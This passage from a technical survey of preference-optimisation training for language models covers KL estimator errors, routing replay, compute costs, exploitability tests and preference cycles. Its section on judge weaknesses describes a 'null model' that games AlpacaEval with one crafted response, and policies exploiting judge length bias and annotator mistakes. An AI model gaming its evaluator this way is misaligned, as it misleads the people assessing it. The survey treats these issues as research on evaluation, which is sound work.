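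*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also shows why standard GRPO doesn't correct the problem. GRPO divides each token's current probability by its old probability. If the training program recomputes the old probability, the ratio contains no information about the sampling program. In a run that did this, the training reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped to nearly zero. If the code instead uses the probability the sampler recorded, the ratio is correct, but the gradient still improves the policy as the training program computes it, not as the sampler does. The reward in that run fell to about 0.4, while VeXact's stayed near 0.93.

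A check on the model after each update supports this explanation. In the first ten steps of training, 17.3% of the sampled tokens' log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their rewards when the run used vLLM, and none did when it used VeXact.

The best correction truncated token weights and discarded whole responses whose total mismatch was too large, and it closely tracked VeXact. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) had earlier proposed masking whole responses in this way. But the thresholds are hard to choose without an exact run to compare against, and discarded responses may contain useful information.

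Training optimises $\pi$, but users receive answers from the sampling program, which computes $\mu$. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap, and importance weighting cannot fix it. In a preference game, a guarantee about $\pi$ therefore doesn't automatically apply to the model people use.

### When the two programs choose different experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If two experts have almost equal router scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model uses. The output may then change abruptly because different parameters produce it. A weight update can also switch experts, so the age of the samples and the mismatch between programs both have larger effects in an MoE model.

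Routing replay records the experts chosen earlier and makes the training program use them again. Vanilla replay reuses the training program's choices from before the first update on a batch, which keeps the experts fixed during later updates. Rollout replay, from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025), reuses the sampling program's choices, so it also removes the routing difference between the two programs.

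Replay changes the policy being trained, however. The gradient improves a model with borrowed routing choices, while the deployed model will make its own. Zheng and colleagues measured how this trade-off changes with the number of updates per batch:

| Updates per batch | Best result |
|---|---|
| 1 | No replay, since rollout replay reduced the mismatch without improving scores |
| 2 | Vanilla replay with clipping |
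| 4 or 8 | Rollout replay with clipping |

With several updates per batch, training collapsed early when either replay or clipping was left out. The single-update result conflicts with earlier reports that rollout replay helps in that setting. The paper suggests that the earlier runs were too short, at no more than 180 steps, and used BF16 sampling, which is a less severe test.

DeepSeek has forced its training program to reuse the experts the sampler chose since an early-2025 version of its V3 model, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) calls this crucial for stability. The recorded choices still become outdated as the router learns, so *PR2* (2026) predicts how the router will change over the next few updates and samples with the predicted routing.

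Sampling can also create a mismatch. Many systems never sample the least likely tokens, to avoid training on nonsense, but the training program still gives those tokens some probability. DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler excluded and excludes them during training too. The EGPO experiment sampled only from the ten most likely tokens, so its sampling distribution similarly differed from its policy.

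### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

The KL penalty can also go wrong when both programs agree perfectly. The exact KL divergence is an average over all responses, so the code estimates it from samples. The simplest estimate, often called K1, is the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ of a sampled response, which on average equals the KL divergence.

Many implementations add this estimate to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the resulting gradient is zero on average:

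$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla1=0$$

The code then applies no penalty, only noise, because it differentiates the value of the sample but mistakenly ignores that a change in the policy also changes which responses it samples.

A common alternative, K3, adds a term that averages zero and makes the estimate less noisy:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1$$

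Differentiating K3 gives, on average, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$, the divergence in the reverse direction. This is an accident of the noise-reducing term, which supplies the whole penalty. Doubling that term would double the penalty without changing the average of the estimate.

Both divergences are smallest when the policy equals the reference, but they lead to different policies when there is also a reward to maximise. The intended solution is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. The reverse penalty gives

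$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that two responses have fixed rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference gives each half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the intended policy gives the better response 88% of the time, compared with 81% under the reverse penalty. With $\beta=0.01$, the intended policy gives the worse response about twice in a billion attempts, while the other gives it 2.4% of the time. In a preference game, K3 would therefore lead to a different equilibrium from the one in the proofs.

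One simple way to get the right gradient is to treat K1 as a fixed number and subtract it from the reward, as Nash-MD-PG does. Another is to differentiate half the square of the log-ratio. This is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient is correct on average.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four combinations by training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on maths problems. The gradients below are for a single choice, such as one token:

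| Estimate | Where the code puts it | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as intended | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$ | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | $\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi)$ | Stable |

The third row probably explains the collapse. When the policy is close to the reference, the two divergences are almost equal, so the penalty nearly disappears. When the policy is further away, the second term can reward it for dropping responses that the reference would give. Using K1 in the reward also produced better models than the other combinations, on maths and on science questions outside the training data.

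The gradient's direction matters more when the policy has to move further. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths with a weak penalty, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL distance. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so the two policies started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL divergence, while K3 made little progress.

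Even when the gradient for each token is correct, a sum of separate token losses ignores that the choice of one token affects how far the policy will drift at later tokens. Including this effect made the imitation experiment converge faster, especially with methods that reduce noise.

DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps K3 but multiplies it by the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled. Because that ratio also depends on the policy, differentiating the product restores the missing part of each token's gradient. The change removes a source of extreme updates too. Without the correction, if the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.01% and the reference gives it 10%, K3 pushes the token back up with a weight of 1,000.

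Later work reaches similar conclusions about the estimators. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that don't write strictly from left to right, and also differentiates the estimates as losses. Training was stable with the squared estimate, collapsed with K1 and had spikes with K3. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise by computing the divergence over all possible next tokens at each position of a sampled response.

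Regression methods such as DPO and INPO build the reference into their losses, so they don't need a separate KL estimate. But adding a correction for the sampling program can cause a related problem. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a squared loss turns noise in an unbiased KL estimate into bias if the code uses the same samples for the error and its derivative. Setting negative estimates to zero also causes bias, even though a true KL divergence can't be negative.

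### Clipping and length normalisation

Clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO, limits how much the policy learns from an old sample. Once a token in a good response is, say, 20% more likely than it was before the batch, its gradient becomes zero. The same happens to a token in a bad response once it is 20% less likely.

Clipping changes the objective, because some tokens stop contributing to the gradient even if the exact update would move them much further. It also only weakly limits how much the probability of a whole response can change. If each of 100 tokens becomes 20% more likely, the response becomes about 80 million times as likely. Clipping can prevent sudden damage, but it is a poor substitute for the KL penalty that defines the update target.

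*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that clipping matters much more in GRPO than the importance weights do. Zheng and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this for repeated updates, where clipping was essential, but their single-update runs needed the weights. The two mechanisms address different problems, and the documentation of verl, a widely used training library, describes a design that keeps them separate. It uses one ratio to correct for the program that generated the sample and another to limit how far the policy has moved since the batch began.

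DeepSeek-V3.2 adds a more selective rule, which ignores responses with below-average rewards if the current policy is now much less likely to give them than the sampling program was. Responses with above-average rewards stay in the data however old they are. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that this improved stability in some runs, but the gradient now treats the two kinds of response differently by design.

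Length normalisation divides a response's gradient by its number of tokens. For a policy gradient with a win-rate reward, the effective score becomes the win rate minus one half, all divided by the length. A 100-token response that wins 60% of the time scores 0.001, more than a 400-token response that wins 80% of the time (0.00075). Among responses that lose more often than they win, the bias favours longer ones, because a 400-token response that wins 20% of the time gets a smaller penalty than a 100-token one that wins 40%.

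For a tabular policy without a KL penalty, length normalisation would change the path of training but not where it can stop. If every response the policy gives has the same normalised score, that score must be zero, because the policy's average win rate against itself is one half. Training a neural network, though, requires compromises between responses, and the weights that normalisation gives them affect those compromises. Zheng and colleagues found that length normalisation kept training stable but lowered the final maths scores.

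Normalising only the KL term is more serious because it weakens the penalty on longer responses. This may have happened in the online IPO runs with $\beta=1$.

### Does any of this hold for preference rewards?

The VeXact runs used maths problems with checkable answers, as did the controlled experiments on mismatch by Thinking Machines and by Qi and Zheng and their colleagues. The main KL experiments did too, apart from the imitation test and some general reasoning tasks. None of these experiments used a preference model as the reward or measured win rates against a changing opponent.

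*DeepSeek-V3.2* comes closest. Its main reinforcement learning stage combined reasoning and agent tasks with human-alignment training. In the alignment training, a reward model scored general responses against a rubric for each prompt. The corrections were therefore used in a large run that included preference-like rewards, but DeepSeek doesn't report their effect on the alignment tasks separately.

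The gradient formulas apply to any reward, so the KL errors should carry over directly to preference training. The size of the mismatch problem is less certain, because it depends on response length. Maths responses in these experiments could run to 8,000 or 32,000 tokens, while many chat answers have a few hundred. Under the same assumptions as before, 1,000 weighted responses of 200 tokens would be worth about 670 unweighted ones, compared with 18 at 2,000 tokens. Preference training on short answers may therefore have avoided the worst of the problem, but models that reason at length before answering would lose that advantage.

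Training on pairs gives only limited protection. When the samples come from $\mu$, the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is no longer zero, so even a constant reward would move the policy. Online IPO cancels this effect by subtracting one response's gradient from the other's. GRPO's group average also cancels it, but GRPO still collapsed.

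## How large are the models on which these methods have been tested?

The main published experiments with equilibrium-seeking methods use models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Developers have run preference training on much larger models, up to about a trillion parameters, but they used DPO, reward-based policy gradients or related regressions, and did not claim to reach the equilibrium of a preference game.

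### The record for equilibrium-seeking methods

| Method | Largest policy | Length of training | Annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | T5X-Large, 0.77B | 10,000 steps | 3B preference model |
| Online IPO | T5X-Large, 0.77B | Up to 30,000 steps | 3B preference model |
| DNO-Prct, original | Orca-2.5, 7B | 6 rounds | GPT-4 Turbo |
| DNO-Prct, re-run by Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8B | 3 rounds | GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B |
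| SPPO | Llama 3, 8B | 3 rounds | 0.4B preference model |
| INPO | Llama 3, 8B | 3 rounds | 8B preference or reward model |
| MPO | Llama 3, 8B | 4 rounds | Trained preference model |
| DENPO | Llama 3, 8B | 3 rounds | 8B reward model |
| MNPO | Gemma 2, 9B | 3 rounds | 8B reward models |

The runs that follow their proofs most closely use even smaller models. COMAL's 42 iterations used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, EGPO's experiment used one with 2 billion, and Nash Prox's used one with 4 billion. Munos and colleagues chose their 0.77-billion-parameter policy to save computation.

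The largest run, from *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, gives only modest support for the equilibrium-seeking losses. GPT-5-mini was the judge:

| Method on Gemma-2-9B-it | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% |

In the MNPO runs, INPO leads SPPO by 0.1 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 9.8 in the INPO paper's experiment on a supervised Llama model. These runs are the largest experiment in the record, but they couldn't test preferences that contain cycles because their annotator, ArmoRM, scores each response separately. A variant that gave each player a different reward model reached 59.6% on AlpacaEval, but the paper acknowledges that its convergence guarantee doesn't cover that game, because the players no longer share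 one preference function.

The choice of annotator can matter as much as the choice of loss. When Zhang and colleagues replaced an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a preference model of the same size, INPO's AlpacaEval score rose from 37.6% to 42.6%. Annotator size may matter less above a certain point. Munos and colleagues trained preference models with 110 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on summaries. The larger models agreed with people more often, but the gain from 3 billion to 11 billion was small.

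Newer variants have mostly kept to the same scale. *S-SPPO* used the same base models and 0.4-billion-parameter annotator as SPPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 41.0%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO, and its answers were about 11% longer.

Iterative DPO has been tested on a larger model. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, which Wu and colleagues include in their comparisons, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 judged its own responses and then trained on them with DPO. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.9% after the first round to 20.4% after the third, while its answers more than doubled in length.

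### What gets more expensive

The compute required explains part of the gap. As a rough rule, generating a token takes two arithmetic operations per parameter and training on one takes six. For each prompt, INPO generates eight responses and trains on two of them. If all the responses are equally long, generation takes 16 operations per parameter and training takes 12 for each token of response length.

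Generation is also slower than you would expect from this count, because the model produces tokens one after another, whereas training processes a whole response at once. Both take about 50 times as much arithmetic with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion.

Memory use also grows with model size. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training, including gradients and optimiser state, and 2 bytes for a frozen one. PPO trains two of its four models and freezes the other two, so it needs 36 bytes per parameter if all four are the same size. That is 288 gigabytes for models with 8 billion parameters and 14.6 terabytes for models with 405 billion, enough to fill 183 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. These totals exclude the memory needed to process text.

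Equilibrium-seeking methods avoid some of this because they need no value model, and regression methods avoid more of it. INPO, for example, compares the new policy with two frozen ones, but a developer can compute the frozen policies' probabilities for the stored responses once and then unload both models. Nash-MD-PG must keep the reference model loaded because its token-by-token mixing uses that model during generation.

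Pairwise comparison adds a cost that a reward model doesn't have. With $K$ responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$ annotator calls. INPO's knockout tournament takes fewer. For eight responses, it plays four first matches, three more among the winners, three more among the losers and a final check of the best against the worst, which makes 11. When $K$ is a power of two, the total is $3K/2-1$:

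| Responses per prompt | Every pair | Knockout | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 11 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 23 | 16 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 95 | 64 |

With 60,000 prompts and 16 responses each, comparing every pair takes 7.2 million annotator calls, or 14.4 million if the annotator compares each pair in both orders to cancel position bias. If prompts have 100 tokens and responses have 500, each comparison covers 1,100 tokens. With one order per pair, the annotator processes 132,000 tokens per prompt, while the policy generates 8,000.

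Comparing every pair of responses was practical for SPPO because its annotator had only one twentieth as many parameters as the policy. With five 500-token responses per prompt, the annotator reads 11,000 tokens and the policy writes 2,500. Because the annotator is so much smaller, it needs only about 22% as much arithmetic as generation does. An annotator the size of the policy would need 4.4 times as much as generation.

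The number of comparisons doesn't have to grow with the square of the number of responses. If each of the 16 responses is compared with only four others, 32 comparisons are enough, but the win rate is noisier, with a standard error of up to 0.25 instead of 0.13. A knockout needs even fewer comparisons, but it identifies only a likely best and worst response, without estimating how often either wins.

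Exact exploration is harder to make efficient. ENPO's repeated win-rate estimates require $t^2(t+1)$ verdicts in round $t$, which is about a billion in round 1,000. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* suggests that better sampling might reduce this number.

### What developers of larger models disclose

Several developers have published at least part of their recipes. Meta described Llama 3 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and Llama 4 in a much shorter announcement in 2025. The Allen Institute for AI published *Tülu 3* (2024) and later applied its recipe to a model with 405 billion parameters. It also published *Olmo 3* (2025). Cohere published *Command A* (2025), Apple published *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024), and Moonshot AI published *Kimi K2* (2025).

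| Model | Preference loss | New responses from the model | Source of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405B | DPO plus a term that raises the winner's likelihood | Over six rounds | People |
| Tülu 3, 405B | Length-normalised DPO | Once, mixed with other models' responses | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | DPO | None in the DPO stage | A larger model's response always counts as the winner over a smaller one's |
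| Command A, 111B | Alternates an offline loss (SRPO) with an online one (CoPG) | During the online phases | A reward model in the online phases |
| Apple's server model, size undisclosed | Policy gradient with a mirror-descent penalty | Throughout reinforcement learning | A reward model fitted to human comparisons |
| Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Undisclosed online method, then DPO | Online, interval undisclosed | Undisclosed |
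| Kimi K2, about 1,000B | Squared regression on log-ratios | At each iteration | The model's own pairwise judgments, where no automatic check exists |

Llama 3 was trained on preferences in batches, with a model about 45 times as large as the one in the largest equilibrium-seeking run. After each round, Meta collected new comparisons using its latest models, and people usually compared responses from two different models. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, particularly at following instructions. These advantages offer a practical explanation for DPO's popularity at this scale that doesn't depend on equilibrium theory.

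Tülu 3's length normalisation may help control length, but it changes the solution that DPO aims at. It divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens, so a response ten times as long needs a log-ratio ten times as large for the same implicit reward. In the exact method, the reward alone determines how the reference policy is reweighted, but here the response's length also matters.

Command A was trained with SRPO (Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization), whose loss does come from a game. One policy writes a response, a second tries to improve it, and the first learns to leave as little room for improvement as possible. This resembles the Stackelberg game of Pásztor and colleagues more than the simultaneous game behind Nash-MD and SPO. SRPO learns from a fixed dataset, so its use in a 111-billion-parameter model isn't evidence that an on-policy equilibrium method works at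 that size.

Kimi K2 comes closest to the exact updates in form. For each prompt, the previous policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ writes $K$ responses, and training minimises the average over them of

$$\Big(r(y_i)-\bar r-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i)}\Big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that $r(y_i)$ were the response's win rate within its group, counting a comparison with itself as one half. The average $\bar r$ would then be exactly one half, and with $\tau=\eta$ the loss would match SPPO's up to a constant factor.

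For tasks without a checkable answer, K2 ranks its own responses by comparing them in pairs against a set of rubrics. This suggests that regression on the results of pairwise self-play can work at a trillion parameters. However, Moonshot doesn't present the method as a search for a Nash equilibrium or explain in its report how it turns the rankings into the number $r$. Many of K2's training tasks had automatic checks instead, so self-judging was only one part of the run. The judge model also changes during training, whereas the proofs assume a fixed preference function.

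Apple's update has a related form, limiting each step with a KL penalty towards the current policy, as in mirror descent, instead of clipping as PPO does. The reward is an ordinary score from a reward model. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters, was also trained with scores, combining GRPO with rubric-based scoring.

Large developers have adopted several ingredients of the exact algorithms, including repeated sampling, mirror-descent penalties and pairwise judging. This is good evidence that the ingredients are feasible and useful, but not that the algorithms' guarantees still hold, because none of the developers' reports tests whether a trained policy reached an update target or an equilibrium. The smaller academic runs don't show that the guarantees hold either, and Tsai and colleagues state that DNO-Prct doesn't have the guarantees of exact DNO.

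The recipes in the table also date from 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, and their developers may train them quite differently.

### Do the gains hold up as models grow?

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) is the widest published test of model size. It covers more than 20 models from the GLM-4 family, trained with PPO and GRPO, with policies of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on maths, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

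Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models limit how much the larger policies improve. A fixed reward model may well become less useful as the policy's ability approaches or exceeds its own. But a larger policy also starts with higher scores, which leaves it less room to improve, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

For the 9-billion-parameter policy, they also varied the reward model and the number of responses per prompt. The figures are PPO's average scores on five benchmarks, on which the starting model scored 50.7:

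| Reward model | 4 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |

Enlarging the reward model helped more than quadrupling the number of responses, but neither gain carried over to general chat. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language alignment, the smaller reward model gave clearly better policies, and performance dropped with 16 responses. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model overfitted to noise in the human preferences.

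Adding more prompts helped little. With over 200,000 available, the reward kept rising during training, but scores on most reasoning benchmarks levelled off early. Using the reward model to pick the best of several responses also improved results much more than training on the same number of responses. The reward model could therefore identify better responses than the trained policy learned to write, which suggests that the policy update is a second bottleneck.

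The quality of added prompts may matter more than their number. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) selected training prompts before running PPO. Raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts. Prompts chosen with a small model also helped a larger one, so developers may not need to repeat the selection with the larger model.

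Later work on compute has been more systematic, but mostly with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on maths problems and fitted the pass rate $R$ on held-out problems as a function of compute $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run predicted the second half well. Many design choices changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling, while a few, including the loss and numerical precision, changed the ceiling.

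Most of these runs used an 8-billion-parameter model. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters reached a higher ceiling, and overtook the smaller model's best result with about a sixth of the training compute. Hou and colleagues found a different pattern, although they measured gains rather than ceilings. One likely reason for the difference is that an automatic check of a maths answer, unlike a learned reward model, stays equally accurate however capable the policy becomes.

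Of the size comparisons described earlier, Song and colleagues' also used a fixed reward, and Tang and colleagues' stopped at 11 billion parameters.

Nobody appears to have fitted a comparable compute curve for a preference game. A policy's win rate against itself is always one half, however much it improves, so plotting that rate would not show progress. A curve would need a fixed opponent or a measurement of exploitability, and a fixed opponent stops being informative once the policy beats it nearly every time.

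## Can present tests tell whether a method came closer to its objective?

The proofs bound exploitability or the distance to an update target, but papers mostly report win rates against one fixed opponent. The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders, even without a preference cycle. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the equilibrium policy always answers A. Against a benchmark opponent that always answers C, that policy has a win rate of 60%, while a policy that always answers B has a win rate of 88%.

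A fixed opponent does give some information. Exploitability is the best opponent's win rate minus one half, so any particular opponent $\mu$ sets a lower limit on it:

$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathcal{P}(\mu\succ\pi)-\tfrac12$$

In its main run, the original DNO-Prct won 25.0% of its AlpacaEval comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo before length correction. By that judge's verdicts, its exploitability was therefore at least 0.25, half the largest possible value. Once a policy wins more than half the time, the benchmark no longer gives a useful lower bound on exploitability. A policy that scores 60% could be closer to or further from the equilibrium than one that scores 55%.

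DNO's improvement guarantee doesn't fill this gap. As Tsai and colleagues point out, it compares each policy with its predecessor, using the training prompts and preference function. It therefore doesn't imply that benchmark scores will rise.

The distance to the update target is easier to check, at least in part. A developer could sample new pairs from the old policy, estimate their win rates, and compare the differences with the log-ratios the network learned. This would measure the fit on typical responses, but not on the rare ones a large update favours.

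### Training an opponent

Training an opponent gives a better estimate of exploitability. The developer freezes the policy $\pi$ and trains a second model, the exploiter, using $\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi)$ as the reward for each response $y$. With $\pi$ frozen, the reward function is fixed, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method can maximise it. The estimate is the exploiter's win rate against $\pi$ on new prompts, minus one half.

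Training an exploiter against a policy gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, because a better exploiter might exist. Training can stop too early, the exploiter's network may be too small, or the winning response may be so rare that the exploiter never samples it. So although a successful exploiter proves that a policy is exploitable, a failed one is only weak evidence that it isn't. Comparing two methods this way is also risky, because the policy with the lower estimate may be just as exploitable but harder to train against.

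Sampling error also limits what these tests can detect. With 805 prompts and one verdict each, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so an exploiter's 53% win rate could be due to chance.

Researchers have used this test in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training PPO exploiters against frozen policies in a two-player game. The exploiters eventually won more than half their games against the policies from every method tested, so no method had reached the equilibrium. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies the same test to Solly, an agent that plays liar's poker. A small network was enough for the exploiter, because playing a frozen opponent is much simpler than self-play.

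Nobody appears to have published an estimate of exploitability for a language model in a preference game. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* measures exploitability only in synthetic games, and gives pairwise win rates for its 4-billion-parameter model. Its method, Nash Prox, beat online IPO 56.3% of the time, which implies that online IPO's exploitability was at least about 0.06 under the judge used for that comparison. Nash Prox beat every method it was compared with, so these results give no positive lower bound on its exploitability.

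Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, because they train an opponent alongside the policy. But they report how often the policy beats a Nash-MD baseline, not how often the opponent beats the policy.

Testing against many existing models takes less compute. Xu and colleagues found that rankings based on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts changed with the baseline model. Comparing all 20 models with one another instead raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing the equilibrium among a pool of models separately for each kind of prompt. The winners are the models with positive probability in that equilibrium. This allows for cycles, but it can't reveal a weakness that no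 model in the pool exploits.

### When the judge is the weak point

An exploiter can also win by fooling the judge. Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues showed this in 2025 on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a "null model" that gave the same specially crafted response to every prompt, regardless of the question. Tsai and colleagues report that it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, far above any trained model's score in the experiments described so far.

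Ordinary training is unlikely to find such an extreme response, but it can exploit weaker biases. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) compares judges' choices between long answers to questions with people's choices. GPT-4o's choice matched the human one 69.4% of the time. In 248 of the 419 disagreements, GPT-4o picked the longer answer and people picked the shorter one. A simple statistical model using nine measures of answer quality did almost as well, at 68.3%.

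A judge may also favour student models trained on data from a model related to it. Dawei Li and colleagues found this "preference leakage" in a 2026 study that Tsai and colleagues cite. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the two models belonged to the same family. The score is a relative measure, so we can't simply subtract it from a win rate. Preference leakage is a serious concern for DNO-Prct because both studies of the method used one model as teacher, annotator and judge in their main runs.

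### How often are preferences intransitive?

Equilibrium methods have their clearest advantage over reward-based methods when preferences contain cycles, so it matters how common cycles are. Several papers besides that of Xu and colleagues have now measured this for language models used as annotators. *LFQA-HP-1M* covers three judges, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) covers Llama 3 models on two standard preference datasets. Ahmed and colleagues tested PairRM, the small preference model that SPPO used as its annotator.

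| Annotator | Material | Rate of intransitive verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| PairRM | Model outputs | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | Long answers | 4.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 | 10.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | Long answers | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Long answers | 15.3% |

A judge that decided each of three comparisons by a coin flip would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Its preference function would still have no cycle, because every probability would be one half. GPT-3.5-Turbo's earlier rate of 21% to 23% is close to 25%, so many of its cycles may have been noise. A cycle in single verdicts matters to an equilibrium method only if it persists when the judge repeats the comparisons.

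The rate of cycles in majority votes also needs a chance baseline. *TASTE* (2026), a study of graphic design preferences, calculates that five raters who ranked four designs at random would produce a majority cycle about 21% of the time.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a model's choices can mix several consistent orderings, as a population's votes can. Such a mixture may be a simple explanation for even a persistent cycle of preferences.

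Human judgments are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They chose the same response 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the 30% disagreement between GPT-4o and people may therefore come from human inconsistency.

The largest human datasets contain little sign of preference cycles that would help predict votes. After allowing for sampling noise, Xing estimates that giving each model a single score loses about 0.0013 bits per vote on Chatbot Arena, where a vote between evenly matched models carries one bit. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied about 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 language models and found that allowing for intransitive preferences barely improved predictions of unseen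 votes.

Bakshi and colleagues did find that the Bradley–Terry model fails in another way, because people separate related models more sharply than its scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times the predicted value.

Multiplying a score difference by a positive number makes a preference stronger or weaker but never reverses it, so preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry assumption without forming a cycle. A false Bradley–Terry assumption is therefore not enough to show that an equilibrium method will help, although a badly fitted reward can still rank responses wrongly.

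Bakshi and colleagues hypothesize that the misfit might matter more in on-policy training, where annotators compare two samples from the same policy, because such samples are the most closely related. Xu and colleagues also found more cycles among similar models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were intransitive on 8.5% of instructions when three models were closely matched and on 4.0% when their abilities were far apart.

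Arena votes can't show how common preference cycles are among responses to a single prompt, because pooling votes over many prompts can hide cycles as well as create them. A direct test would need many people to judge the same three responses. Distinguishing a 55% preference from an even split at two standard errors takes about 400 votes per pair, or 1,200 for all three pairs.

Existing training data may also lack the evidence needed to answer this question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that corrects or down-weights cyclic labels when they contradict a trusted reward model. This filtering is sensible if the cycles are mistakes, but it also removes evidence of real cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) introduces a preference model with separate parts for rankings and cycles. The model learned both in a direct test, but the researchers had constructed the cycles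 themselves.

On present evidence, preference cycles give equilibrium methods little advantage on average for ordinary chat. Cycles could still matter on particular prompts, especially where groups want different things.

### Why closer optimisation can make a model worse

A more faithful algorithm optimises more closely for its annotator's preferences, including the mistaken ones. Suppose the starting policy gives a good response 49.5% of the time, a mediocre one 49.5% and a bad one 1%. People and the annotator both prefer the good response to the mediocre one 80% of the time. But people prefer the bad response to either of the others only 20% of the time, while the annotator prefers it 90% of the time.

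On pairs from the starting policy, the annotator seems fairly accurate, with a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points. The table shows the result of one exact SPO update for different values of $\eta$, with smaller values allowing larger changes:

| $\eta$ | Win rate over starting policy, by annotator | Win rate over starting policy, by people |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 50.0% | 50.0% |
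| 1 | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| 0.2 | 60.6% | 57.5% |
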